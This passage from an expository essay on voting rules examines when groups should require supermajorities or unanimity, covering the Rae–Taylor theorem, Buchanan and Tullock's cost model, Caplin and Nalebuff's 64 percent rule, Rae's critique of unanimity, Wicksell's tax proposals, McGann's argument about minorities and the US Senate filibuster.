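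E's preference for unanimity also depends on knowing that her favored option will be the default. Schmitz and Tröger give the example of an election in which one of two candidates needs two thirds of the vote and the other wins otherwise. Every voter would want her own candidate to be the default, so they could not agree on which candidate should need two thirds. If the rule had to treat the candidates alike, and each voter thought the others equally likely to support either one, simple majority would give every voter the best chance of winning, even though she already knew which candidate she preferred.

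## How large a majority should be required

Simple majority is the best rule in the Rae–Taylor theorem because the theorem assumes that blocking a wanted change is as bad as imposing an unwanted one. If one is worse than the other, simple algebra gives the threshold that does the most good overall.

### When unwanted change hurts more

Suppose closing the square would make each supporter better off by 1 unit and each opponent worse off by λ units. If a share *y* of the members supports closing, the gain is *y* per member and the loss is λ(1 − *y*). The closure does more good than harm when *y* > λ(1 − *y*), which is the same as

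*y* > λ/(1 + λ).

| Harm to an opponent (λ) | Share of votes a proposal must exceed |
|---|---|
| ½ | 33.3% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |

Unanimity is the best rule only if one opponent would lose at least as much as everyone else combined would gain. With *n* voters, that means λ must be at least *n* − 1, which is 4 in the council of five and 99 in an assembly of 100. This defense of unanimity is therefore harder to make for larger groups.

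Inverting the formula shows that a threshold *t* makes sense if λ is about *t*/(1 − *t*). As of 1998, according to Goodin and List, nearly a third of American states required three fifths, two thirds or three quarters of the legislature to raise taxes. Those thresholds correspond to a λ of 1.5, 2 and 3. It is hard to believe that an unwelcome tax increase is twice as painful in some states as in others. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum required 55 percent of the votes, which corresponds to a λ of only 1.2, although leaving a country is much harder to undo than a tax increase.

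Schwartzberg objects that any threshold above one half is arbitrary, since there is no more reason to choose 60 percent than 70 or 80. Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, reply that the right threshold can depend on the context without being arbitrary. The formula partly supports them, since it turns a view about harm into a required majority. But people then have to agree on λ, and those who prefer the default have an incentive to say that λ is high.

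λ does not have to be greater than 1, either. The US Supreme Court agrees to hear a case if four of its nine justices want to, presumably because hearing an unimportant case does less harm than turning away an important one.

### The cost of reaching agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock instead add up two costs that a person can expect under each rule. The external cost comes from group decisions that go against her, and it falls to zero as the threshold rises to unanimity. The cost of reaching agreement rises with the threshold.

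This second cost rises steeply as the threshold approaches unanimity. If three votes are enough and B asks too much for hers, A can go to C instead. Under unanimity A needs every vote, so each member can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal. Buchanan and Tullock also count the deals that never happen, so they do account for blocked change, but as a cost of bargaining.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. The figures below are invented, but the costs rise and fall as Buchanan and Tullock describe, both for ordinary decisions, such as those about fire safety and mosquito control, and for decisions that change people's property rights, such as rezoning land.

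| Votes needed | Cost of agreement | Harm, ordinary decisions | Total | Harm, property rights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | **7** | 18 | 21 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 23 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | **16** |

Three votes is the best threshold for ordinary decisions in this example only because of the numbers chosen. Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about one half, and write that 51 percent "would not seem to be much preferable to 49 per cent". They say one half would be special only if one of the two cost curves had a sharp kink there, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims it does.

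The economist Dennis Mueller has drawn the agreement-cost curve with a kink at one half, as Nguyen (2024) notes in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*. There is good reason to expect a kink there. If two votes are enough to act, A and B can close the square on Monday and D and E can reopen it on Tuesday. With a threshold of three, someone has to change her mind before the decision can be reversed. But this is only a reason not to go below one half. Whether to go above it still depends on the two costs.

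Nguyen argues that the lowest total may be at one of the extremes, as it is for property rights in the table. A threshold of four then combines a lot of haggling with very little protection. Nguyen adds that the cost of agreement may rise more slowly toward the end, because people are easier to persuade once many others have agreed. If both curves bend this way, the lowest total is always at an extreme. Several thresholds may also be equally good. If the cost of winning over each additional voter exactly equals the harm prevented, every threshold has the same total, although Nguyen concedes that this is unrealistic.

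Nguyen takes the lower extreme to mean leaving the matter to private choice. This doesn't quite fit Buchanan and Tullock's original model, in which the lowest threshold lets any one member commit the whole group. A member could, for example, have her own street repaired at everyone's expense. To Buchanan and Tullock, this would be much worse than private choice, which they treat as a separate alternative. They think a group should decide something collectively only if some threshold makes the total cost lower than it would be under private choice.

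The model also assumes that people do not know which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say the model has little relevance to a society split into predictable camps, with one already dominant. That is a large exception, since many people want a high threshold to protect them from a dominant camp.

### Thresholds that prevent cycles

A higher threshold can also stop a group from repeatedly returning to options it has already replaced. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) lists this as one of two purposes of supermajority requirements. The other is to protect the status quo from "accidental majorities".

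In the cycle over the council's grant, only the bandstand's win over the playground had four votes. Under a four-fifths rule the other two wins do not count, so there is no cycle. More generally, three options cannot form a cycle if a win requires more than two thirds of the votes. Someone who ranks three options can agree with at most two of the three wins in a cycle, so the three winning shares cannot add up to more than 200 percent. With *m* options, the same reasoning gives a threshold of (*m* − 1)/*m*, or 90 percent for ten options.

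Many choices have far more than ten options. For example, a council can set a speed limit or a parking fee at any level. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Econometrica, July 1988) that a 64 percent majority can still be enough. They extended the result to a wider range of preferences in *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991).

In the simplest version, each issue is a dimension and each option is a point. Each voter has a favorite point and prefers options closer to it. The favorite points are spread evenly across a convex region, one without holes or dents. The result concerns the mean of all the favorite points.

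Suppose there are two issues and the favorites fill a triangle. A line through the mean, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with two thirds of the height and therefore (2/3)² = 4/9 of the area. The other 5/9 of the voters would all like to move a little way toward their side of the line, so the mean can lose by 55.6 percent to 44.4. No rival can beat it by more, and no other convex shape is worse for it than a triangle. With *d* issues, the largest share that can prefer a rival to the mean is

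1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))*ᵈ*.

This is 50 percent for one issue, 55.6 percent for two, 57.8 percent for three and 61.4 percent for ten. It stays below 1 − 1/*e* (where *e* ≈ 2.718), or about 63.2 percent, however many issues there are.

Voters can be spread unevenly as long as their density is concave, which rules out separate clusters and long thin tails. The mean position can then face a slightly larger opposing majority, so each number of issues requires the majority previously needed for one more issue. This is 55.6 percent for one issue and 57.8 percent for two. The limit as the number of issues grows is unchanged.

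Under a 64 percent rule, a group that had adopted the mean would therefore never replace it. But the group might not adopt the mean in the first place. If the default is somewhere else and at most 60 percent of voters prefer any one alternative to it, the default stays.

Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, report that the procedure Venice developed in 1268 to elect its doge used a supermajority that matches Caplin and Nalebuff's formula. However, a single case is weak evidence that such thresholds work for the reason the theorem gives.

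The guarantee fails when voters form separate camps. Suppose three equal camps sit at the corners of a triangle. Wherever the policy is, two of the camps would gain by moving it toward the side between them, so some alternative always beats it by two to one. Crès and Ünver explain in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (2005) that without Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions, the threshold may have to be as high as *d*/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of issues. That is 75 percent for three issues and 91 percent for ten.

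Crès and Ünver doubt that such cases matter much in practice, because parties bundle many issues into a few ideological positions. They cite research finding that two dimensions account for more than 80 percent of the variation in votes in nearly every US Congress. Their model starts from the worst case and links the issues at random to a few such dimensions. As the number of issues grows, the mean almost always becomes stable even under simple majority. If they are right, preventing cycles requires a much smaller majority than in the worst case, and perhaps only a simple majority.

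### Guarding against mistakes

When a group votes on a question of fact, such as whether a bridge is safe, the worry is that the majority may be wrong. Goodin and List work out how large a lead a group needs to be confident in its answer. They assume that both answers are equally likely at the start, and that members judge independently and are all equally likely to be right.

Suppose each member is right 60 percent of the time. Each vote for "safe" multiplies the odds that the bridge is safe by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for "unsafe" divides them by 1.5. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the size of the lead matters. Being 95 percent sure means odds of 19 to 1. A lead of seven votes gives odds of about 17 to 1 and a lead of eight gives about 26 to 1, so the group needs a lead of eight. In general, if each member is right with probability *p* and the group wants to be more than *c* sure,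 the lead it needs is the smallest whole number greater than

log(1/*c* − 1) / log(1/*p* − 1).

A lead of eight is ten votes to two on a jury of twelve, but only 54 to 46 in an assembly of 100. The council of five can never reach the required certainty, because even a unanimous vote makes it only 88 percent sure.

The figure for the assembly is probably too low. Members who read the same reports or follow the same party do not judge independently, so a hundred of their votes may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent votes would.

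People also don't always vote for what they believe. A juror under unanimity rule may reason that her vote matters only if the other eleven all vote to convict. If they do, they have probably seen strong evidence of guilt, so she votes to convict despite her own doubts. If every juror reasons this way, the verdict won't reflect any of their doubts. Researchers had concluded from such strategic voting that unanimity is uniquely bad at combining information. Bond and Eraslan (2007), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, show that this conclusion depends on the assumption that the group would vote on the same proposal under any rule. That assumption fits a criminal charge better than a council motion, which its author can rewrite to win more votes.

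The group needs a lead of eight to declare the bridge safe and the same lead to declare it unsafe, so the calculation gives the default no advantage. One answer needs a smaller lead than the other only if it was more likely from the start, or if one mistake is worse than the other. For example, if nine out of ten similar proposals had turned out badly, a proposal would need a lead of six just to be more likely good than bad.

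### Higher thresholds for both sides

A symmetrical supermajority rule requires as many votes to reject a proposal as to adopt it. If a council of five needs four votes for either result, a three-to-two vote produces no decision.

Goodin and List prove that a rule must leave some votes without a verdict if it gives a minority a veto and treats the options alike. Suppose any two of five members can block the closure of the square. Equal treatment means that any two can also block a decision to keep it open. In a three-to-two vote, each side can block the other, so neither wins. A group therefore has to give up one of three things. Simple majority rule gives the minority no veto, an ordinary supermajority rule treats the options unequally, and a symmetrical supermajority rule produces no verdict in close votes.

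Sometimes there is a sensible outcome between approving something and banning it. Goodin and List imagine a drug for a mild complaint with mild side effects. The state licenses it if there is 90 percent certainty that it works, and bans it if there is 90 percent certainty that it does more harm than good. Otherwise shops can sell it as a folk remedy without official approval. Someone who wanted a ban has still lost in that case, because the drug is on sale.

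Failing to reach a decision can also give one side power. In Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, candidates needed the support of more than half of registered voters. Turnout was low and many seats stayed empty, which Goodin and List say benefited the Communist Party and the old Soviet elite.

They suggest two ways to fill the gap. One is for judges to work out what follows from decisions the legislature has already made. This is risky under simple majority rule. Suppose A thinks the town must cut exhaust fumes in the square and that this means closing the square. B agrees about the fumes but thinks there are other ways to cut them. C agrees that cutting them would mean closing the square but doesn't think the town needs to cut them. Each premise has majority support, but B and C both oppose the closure.

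Goodin and List's solution is to accept each of three connected propositions only if more than two thirds of the judges vote for it. With eight propositions, each needs more than seven eighths. No majority of that size can then oppose the conclusion, but a smaller majority can. If 70 percent of the judges accept each of two premises, as few as 40 percent may accept both, so 60 percent may reject the conclusion that follows from them.

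Their other suggestion is to let a lower level of government decide. Courts of appeal already do something similar, since a tied vote leaves the lower court's ruling in place. Under that practice, North Dakota's abortion ban would have stayed struck down in 2025, because neither side had the four votes it needed.

Goodin and List accept that there are still winners and losers, but they argue that it is better for people at the lower level to have to make a decision and give reasons for it than to get an outcome automatically. This works best when places can differ without affecting each other much. If the council left the question to the people who live around the square, drivers from the rest of town would have no say, and everyone could probably guess the result beforehand.

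### Three grounds for a higher threshold

Unequal harm, error and instability are different reasons to require more than a simple majority, and they lead to different numbers. In an assembly of 100 where everyone votes, the formulas give the following thresholds:

| Ground | Assumption | Votes needed | What the rule protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal harm | Unwanted change hurts twice as much as wanted change helps | 67 | The default |
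| Error | Members are right 60% of the time and want to be 95% sure | 54 | Neither option |
| Instability | Three issues, with voters spread evenly | 58 | Whichever option is in place |

Of the three, only unequal harm directly supports favoring the default, and only if λ is greater than 1. If λ were ½, 34 members could make the change under the same formula.

The risk of error is a reason to use a rule that treats the status quo and its alternatives equally, unless there is some further reason to trust the status quo. A group worried about instability has reason to protect whatever it has chosen, including a reform it adopted last week. If it only wanted to avoid cycles, it could make its first choice by any fair method and require a supermajority only to reopen the question. Whether stability is valuable enough to justify this is a separate matter.

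The reason for a threshold also affects how it should change when the group grows. Suppose a board of 12 requires ten votes, or 83 percent, and then expands to 100 members. If it chose the threshold because an unwanted change does about four times as much harm as an unwanted status quo, it should now require 81 votes. If it chose the threshold to be 95 percent sure of getting the facts right, it would need only 54.

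## The argument that unanimity gives power to those who like the default

The Rae–Taylor theorem is about how often people get their way. Six years after his first paper on the subject, Rae made an objection to unanimity in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that doesn't depend on probabilities. He criticized writers from Locke to Buchanan and Tullock, as well as the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who thought that only unanimous direct democracy could leave people morally autonomous.

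### Rae's argument in five steps

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Some arrangement has to hold at any given time, because leaving things alone is also a choice.
2. Under unanimity rule, the default holds whenever members fail to agree.
3. The default suits some members better than others.
4. Those it suits can therefore impose it on everyone else, even if there is only one of them. Members who want something different have no such power.
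5. Unequal power like this needs a justification.

Rae's claim that universal consent is impossible follows from step 1 once people disagree. Rae thinks a law can only require an act, forbid it or permit it. Suppose A will accept only a square closed to cars and E only an open one. If the town forbids cars, E lives under a policy she rejects, and if it permits them, A does. The council can still adopt unanimity rule, but it cannot give every member a right to live only under policies she accepts.

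The proof is hard to fault where no compromise would satisfy both A and E. But Rae makes an exception for groups such as a cartel or a pair of traders, where consensus enforces itself because any member can end the joint benefits by leaving. A state is different because it can punish defectors, tolerate a few of them, and find others to cooperate with instead.

Step 2 does not specify the default, and advocates of consent have chosen different ones. John C. Calhoun, who opposed federal tariffs on behalf of South Carolina in 1828, wanted each major interest to have a veto. Rae reads him as wanting protection from existing policies as well as new ones, so that a law would lapse if one of those interests rejected it. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wanted spending to require near-unanimity, and on Rae's reading this applied to continuing spending as well as increasing it. If E depends on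 an existing subsidy, she is safe under a rule that keeps current arrangements until everyone agrees to change them, but she could lose the subsidy under Wicksell's rule.

Step 5 draws on why consent originally appealed to people. The doctrine had force against monarchy and aristocracy because it gave everyone the same right. If it gives some people more power than others, Rae's question applies: "If one asymmetry, why not another?"

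### One project with two defaults

Suppose a project would give A, B, C and D a benefit of 30 each and cost E 40. The five together would gain 80. If the default is no project and side payments are impossible, E votes no and everyone gets nothing.

If the others can pay E, she will accept anything above 40, the amount she would lose, and they will pay anything below 120, their total gain. E can demand any amount between 40 and 120.

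Now suppose the project goes ahead unless all five agree to stop it. E would have to pay each of the others at least 30 for their votes, or at least 120 in all, which is more than the 40 she stands to lose. So the project proceeds, and she gets no compensation.

| Default | Payment to E | Result for each of the other four | Result for E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project, side payments impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
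| No project, E settles for the minimum | 40 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| No project, E gets the maximum | 120 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Project | 0 | 30 | −40 | 80 |

With side payments, the project happens under either default, and the rule and the total are the same. But E gains between 40 and 120 from having the default she prefers.

The default also determines who pays when the project does more harm than good. Suppose the project cost E 150 instead of 40. If the default were no project, the others could offer her at most 120 to accept it, so it would not go ahead and nobody would pay. With the project as the default, E would have to pay the others between 120 and 150 to stop it.

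Side payments therefore partly weaken step 4. A member who likes the default may prefer to give it up for a payment, so her veto need not determine what the council does. But it still determines how much she gets, and the others have to pay her for something they would have had for free under a different default.

### Vetoes used to extract concessions

E protects herself from a loss when she turns down an offer of 35, but if she turns down 100 because she hopes for 110, she is using her veto to make money. Brian Barry, whose *Political Argument* (1965) Rae cites, called this second use an offensive veto. He argued that it could stop worthwhile projects because groups would block them in the hope of winning privileges.

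A can do this as well as E, since A's vote is just as necessary. Suppose E demands 80, and A, who would gain 30 from the project, refuses to contribute and demands a further 30 for voting yes. B, C and D would have to pay 110 between them for a project worth 90 to them. The project fails, although it would have left the five better off by 80 in total. A is bluffing, and so is E once the offer passes 40. If everyone knew what the project was worth to each member, E would still refuse an offer below 40, but A would have no reason to refuse.

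Buchanan and Tullock also worried about members holding out, but they are more optimistic than Barry and expect rational people to reach a deal eventually. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, they accept that the bargaining may cost more than the deal is worth. It tends to cost more in larger groups, where each person feels less responsible if the talks fail.

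One remedy they mention is some towns' zoning rule, which let a property owner get an exemption unless 20 percent of nearby owners objected. A stubborn neighbor would then hesitate to refuse a fair offer, because the others might settle without him.

In the council, a four-fifths rule would let A, B, C and D approve the project by themselves. E could no longer charge somewhere between 40 and 120 for her vote, and she would bear the loss of 40. The rule would prevent blackmail, but it would also remove the compensation. Rae even writes that requiring agreement from all members but one is no different in kind from majority rule or dictatorship. That is true for a member whom the others overrule, although there are usually far fewer such people than under those other rules.

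A veto is also valuable to outsiders. Rae cites Alexander Hamilton's warning in *Federalist* 22 about a country that wants to make peace while its ally wants the war to continue. The ally would find it much easier to bribe enough people to block a peace than to bribe a majority, and under unanimity it would need to bribe only one person.

### Wicksell and voting on spending and taxes together

Wicksell defended near-unanimous voting in an 1896 essay on just taxation. He wanted parliament to vote on each spending proposal together with the taxes that would pay for it. According to *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023), he wanted taxation to be fair in the same way as a voluntary purchase, in which nobody has to pay more for a thing than she thinks it is worth.

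Suppose a bandstand costs 100 and is worth 30 each to A, B, C and D, and 5 to E. If everyone were taxed 20, E would lose 15, so she vetoes the project. If the other four pay 24 each and E pays 4, all five gain. When a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost will always make everyone better off.

If the bandstand costs 130, no division of the cost can leave all five members better off, because it is worth only 125 to them in total. A simple majority could still approve it. With an equal tax of 26 each, four members would gain 4 apiece and outvote E, who would lose 21.

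Wicksell in effect denies step 3. If the council can adjust the taxes until everybody prefers the package, the default no longer suits anyone better than the package does. This is probably the strongest reply to Rae, because it shifts the dispute from whether to act to which terms everybody would accept. Wicksell expected the state to take on more activities under unanimity, since people would stop resisting useful projects once they knew they would never pay more than they had agreed to.

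He also claimed that failure to reach general agreement on any division of the cost proved that the project was not worth having, and that nothing else could prove it. That goes too far, because E may say the bandstand is worth nothing to her so that the others will pay her share, and if enough members do the same, a good project fails. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, connects this difficulty to a later theorem about goods that everyone enjoys whether or not they pay. According to the theorem, no procedure for funding such goods can guarantee an efficient result, honest answers and a balanced budget at the same time.

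Thomas reports that Wicksell listed obstruction by a minority with a veto among the main sources of political injustice, and that he accepted approximate unanimity as a reasonable alternative to full unanimity. Filoso mentions thresholds of three quarters and seven eighths.

Wicksell did not design his unanimity rule to protect the rich. Blankart (1998), in *Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical?*, points out that Wicksell combined it with universal suffrage and proportional representation. Poor people could then have refused taxes that brought them no benefit, and more of the burden would have fallen on the rich. A default of no new taxes could therefore be good for a poor taxpayer.

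Wicksell, however, accepted step 5. He thought consent to taxes was fair only if people's existing property was fair, and wrote that it would be "absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole". He therefore proposed confiscatory taxes on inheritance. But heirs would lose by these taxes and could veto them, so the unanimity rule could never produce the fair starting point it depended on. Filoso argues that Wicksell's two main successors each gave up half of the theory. The economist Richard Musgrave kept the just distribution and let the state impose it without unanimous consent. Buchanan kept consent, but moved it from everyday decisions to the choice of constitutional rules and dropped the requirement of a just starting point.

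Filoso notes that in the American states that require a supermajority to raise taxes, the threshold applies only to revenue. Legislators do not vote on the tax and its benefits as a package. Wicksell's scheme combined the two, which gave opponents a reason to agree.

### Compensation that somebody actually pays

Many economists use a weaker test than Wicksell's. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. Rae credits the formal version to Nicholas Kaldor. The project that costs E 40 passes because the others gain 120, even if they pay E nothing.

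Munger and Vanberg give two reasons why Buchanan insisted that the winners actually pay and that everyone actually agrees. First, he believed that people's preferences form only when they choose, so there is nothing to measure beforehand. Second, he thought that even if preferences existed beforehand, no outside expert could know them. An economist might estimate E's loss at 25 when it is 40, and paying her 25 would leave her 15 worse off, so her agreement is the only good evidence that she has received enough.

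This is a strong argument against imposing a change and calculating the damages afterward. But although agreement can show that a change benefits everyone, refusal does not show that it fails to do so. If E accepts 50, she judges that the project has not harmed her. If she rejects 100, her loss may be more than 100, or she may be holding out for a larger payment.

Buchanan replies by denying step 4. He argues that E is selling something and the others are buying it, so nobody imposes anything on anyone. This describes the bargain fairly, but it assumes that E was entitled to sell the default.

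The same assumption affects what counts as a harm. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock write that if no compensation scheme could win everyone's agreement, leaving aside the cost of organizing it, then an external cost is "only apparent and not real". They mean that removing it would cost more than it was worth. When the project is the default, E cannot afford to pay the others enough to give it up, so by this test her loss of 40 is not real. When the default is no project, they must pay her at least 40 to make up for the same loss.

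Buying someone's consent also requires having something to offer. Rae complains that universal consent would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed somebody's sick child. The child's parents may want the food far more than he wants the coat, but they have nothing he would take in exchange.

### Tullock's comment and Rae's rejoinder

Tullock replied in *Comment on Rae's “The Limits of Consensual Decision”* (1975). He observes that when a market transaction has no side effects on other people, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. When the side effects are trivial, as he thinks they usually are, markets come close to this.

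If Tullock is right, step 1 applies to fewer decisions than it seems to. Five people who want different lunches do not need a common policy on lunch. But Rae's article already treats ownership as a form of power over others that depends on public rules. A market in fur coats needs a law that determines who owns them, and that law is one of the arrangements people may reject. Tullock's point is a better argument for making fewer collective decisions than for making the remaining ones unanimously.

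Tullock also cites work by the economists Harold Hochman and James Rodgers on redistribution that benefits everyone. If the owner of the coats cares about the child, he may be happier after paying for the food, and a transfer could then pass unanimously. This answers Rae's example only when the owner cares, so whether the child eats still depends on him.

Tullock also considers what happens without unanimity. Modern welfare states, he writes, mostly move money within the middle class, and relatively little goes from the wealthy to the poor. This is a reason to doubt that dropping unanimity would do much for the people Rae worries about, though it doesn't refute any of the five steps. It bears on step 5, because a privilege is easier to justify if the alternatives are no better. Rae had partly conceded this in his article, which grants that other voting rules also pass up changes that would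 benefit everyone and also fail to bring about equality. The exchange ended with Rae's *Rejoinder to “Comment” by Gordon Tullock* (1975). Experiments can partly answer how well majorities and vetoes protect minorities in practice.

### Starting from the status quo without approving of it

Critics often accuse Buchanan of defending whatever happens to exist. He rejected this in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). Almost everyone, he writes, would privately prefer some other set of rules, but "we start from here", and the existing rules are special only because they exist. Viktor Vanberg defended the same position in 2004 by distinguishing between starting from the status quo and approving of it.

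The distinction shows that Buchanan was not complacent, but it barely weakens Rae's argument. E has the same power over the square whether her colleagues think the traffic is good or bad. Every reform has to start from the present arrangement, including one that a council passes by simple majority, so having to start there does not mean that everybody must agree to a change.

Buchanan gives a better reply in the same chapter. He argues that people who benefit from the status quo may have good reason to give up some of what they have. He imagines two people, A and B, who would end up with 10 and 2 units if they fought over everything. They agree to disarm, and because this saves them both trouble, they have 15 and 7 instead. Years later, A comes to believe that a fight would leave them with 6 each. B now has much less reason to respect the old agreement, so A may offer to move to 13 and 9.

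This challenges step 4 because it means that those who like an arrangement cannot keep it in place alone. They need others to obey it or someone willing to enforce it. But B gets a better deal only by becoming more dangerous. People too weak to threaten anyone get nothing, however bad their position is. Buchanan deliberately bases the argument on self-interest rather than justice.

Consent is easier to defend where people can choose whether to belong. In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), Viktor Vanberg argues that people who form or join a club show that they agree to its constitution. He adds that they have good reason to let less than the whole membership change particular rules later. A member who dislikes the changes may be able to leave. Munger and Georg Vanberg note, though, that easy exit makes every voting rule less worrying, including majority rule, so it does not favor unanimity.

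Most people never joined their country in this way. Buchanan accepts that those who inherit a constitution may feel no moral duty to honor an agreement they did not make. He suggests they compare their position with what they could expect if everyone renegotiated the rules today. That brings back the problem, because what they could expect depends on what would happen if the talks failed.

### A standard that does not depend on agreement

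Munger and Vanberg's demand that critics supply an independent standard of legitimacy is an objection to step 5. Buchanan doubted that anyone could supply one. In a letter to the economist Warren Samuels, he asked what right either of them had to "impose our private values as criteria for social change".

In *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, a recent account of Buchanan's thought, Viktor Vanberg (2026) explains that if individuals are the only source of value, social arrangements get their legitimacy from the voluntary agreement of the people living under them. Majority rule therefore binds people only if they have agreed to it. On this view, it is the critics of unanimity who have to explain why three councillors may overrule two.

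That is a fair demand, and critics cannot meet it by pointing out that majority rule is neutral between the options unless they also show why neutrality should matter to someone who never accepted it. But the demand applies equally to unanimity. If only agreement makes an arrangement legitimate, an open square that four out of five members reject is not legitimate either. Nor is a rule that keeps it open, if nobody asked them to accept the rule. Under this standard, neither the default nor the majority's proposal is legitimate, so the standard gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

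Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan that avoids this result. On this reading, unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate but may not be necessary. Economics, on this view, is the study of exchange and does not cover other kinds of change. This position is easier to defend, but it removes most of the disagreement with Rae, who could accept it and still argue that a majority may close the square.

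One can also accept all five steps and still defend a veto by supplying the justification that step 5 requires. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) takes this approach to ethnically divided societies, where each community may have a veto to protect its vital interests. It argues that vetoes should have to pass a test of public reason, which broadly means that their defenders must give reasons that other citizens could accept. Someone whose house the council wants to demolish could probably give such reasons, but E, who wants to keep driving through the square, would find it harder.

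## Minorities and efficiency under majority and unanimity rule

Defenders of unanimity also justify the veto by its results, saying that it protects minorities and leads to efficient (Pareto optimal) outcomes. Both claims sound almost true by definition because any member can block a proposal, but blocking proposals does not help someone who is already badly off and needs a change.

### The worst outcome a voter cannot overturn

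The political scientist Anthony McGann proves that raising the voting threshold never improves the worst outcome a voter could be stuck with, and may make it worse. A voter is stuck with an outcome if she cannot find enough allies to replace it with something they would all prefer.

Suppose a change takes four votes, and E and three allies all prefer some alternative to the present arrangement. If it took only three votes, E could drop one ally and still win. So she can escape any outcome under the lower threshold that she could escape under the higher one. Raising the threshold can only add to the outcomes she might be stuck with.

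Suppose the five members of the council have divided 100 so that A, B, C and D have 25 each and E has nothing. If three or four votes are enough, E can propose taking A's 25 and sharing it with as many allies as she needs. Under unanimity, A would veto this, and whoever stood to lose from any other proposal would veto that, so E is left with nothing.

Taken alone, the argument would favor thresholds below a majority. McGann stops at simple majority because lower thresholds let two groups keep reversing each other's decisions.

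McGann imagines someone who must choose a rule without knowing her interests or the default, and who picks the rule with the best worst case, as the philosopher John Rawls recommended. Someone who knows the default may choose differently. If D already has 40 of the 100, unanimity rule guarantees that she keeps it, whereas a majority could take it all. McGann replies that nobody can be this sure of the default over the lifetime of a constitution. A high threshold for changing a law protects its wording, but the law's effects can still change, as those of privacy laws did when computers arrived.

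He also gives an example with eight voters, who could be a committee choosing where to hold a weekly clinic. Three members live in Ashby, three in Barton and two in Corby, villages at the corners of a triangle, and each wants the clinic as close to home as possible.

| Votes needed | Who can move the clinic | Who can block a move alone | Sites no coalition can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two villages | Nobody | None |
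| 6 | Ashby and Barton together | Ashby or Barton | The line from Ashby to Barton |
| 7 | All three villages together | Any village | The whole triangle |

When five votes are enough, Corby's two members can pass a proposal with either of the other villages, so they have as much bargaining power as anyone. When six are needed, Corby and one other village are a vote short. Ashby and Barton can then agree on a site between their villages, and Corby has no influence.

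When seven votes are required, Corby gets a veto because its two members are enough to block a proposal. But if the clinic is already on the road between Ashby and Barton, a veto won't bring it closer to Corby. Higher thresholds therefore help minorities only if they are large and united enough to block proposals and find the default acceptable. Smaller or more scattered minorities lose influence.

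A blocking minority may defend an arrangement it dislikes because it fears that one change will lead to others it would like even less. Laing and Slotznick observed this in a laboratory experiment in 1987.

### Permanent minorities

If A, B and C always vote together, D and E gain little from being free to form a coalition, because none of the other three will join them. McGann's theorem still holds, because the default under unanimity might be exactly what A, B and C want, and D and E would be stuck with that too. But if D and E know that the default is acceptable to them, they are much safer with a veto.

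McGann replies that majorities rarely stay together when a group decides many issues. D and E can offer C almost everything C wants on other issues in return for the one thing they cannot do without. A and B know this, so they have a reason to treat D and E well enough that D and E do not try to win C over. James Madison similarly argued in 1787 that a large republic would contain too many interests for one majority to hold together.

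Despite their sympathy for unanimity, Buchanan and Tullock give an example that supports McGann. They thought a national referendum might conceivably ban Southern Democrats from receiving free radio time, but that Congress never would. The minority's supporters would promise their votes on other bills to anyone who helped defeat the ban.

McGann points to the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, where legislatures elected by proportional representation decide by simple majority. Different combinations of parties take turns in government, and none of these countries is especially unstable. But their parties disagree on several issues at once. Where religion or ethnicity determines how people vote on nearly everything, C has little reason to listen to D and E. McGann's argument therefore offers little to a minority like the one in Northern Ireland, where the Ulster Unionist Party governed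 without a break from 1921 to 1972 with support mainly from the Protestant majority.

### The filibuster and civil rights

The United States Senate provides a historical test. Opponents of a bill can prevent a vote by prolonging the debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending the debate now takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, and until 1975 it took two thirds.

Southern senators used the filibuster against civil rights bills for decades. In 1946, a bill against racial discrimination in employment failed because the Senate voted only 48 to 36 to end debate, short of the required two-thirds. In 1964, the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end a filibuster of more than two months against the Civil Rights Act.

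White southerners and Black Americans were both minorities, and the rule protected white southerners, who preferred the status quo. Robert Dahl argued in 1956 that the filibuster and equal representation of the states in the Senate had obstructed basic rights far more often than they had protected them. He also saw no evidence that rights were safer in the United States than in European democracies with fewer checks on the majority.

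This is strong evidence against the general claim that high thresholds protect minorities, but it does little to support majority rule either. Southern legislatures had passed their segregation laws by ordinary majorities. Most Black southerners could not vote, so they had nothing to trade in the shifting coalitions that McGann relies on. And now that the Civil Rights Act is law, the filibuster makes it harder to repeal.

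### Reaching an efficient outcome

The claim about efficiency is easier to test in a laboratory. Under unanimity, each change that passes should leave everyone at least as well off as before, but the group may stop while other such changes are still possible.

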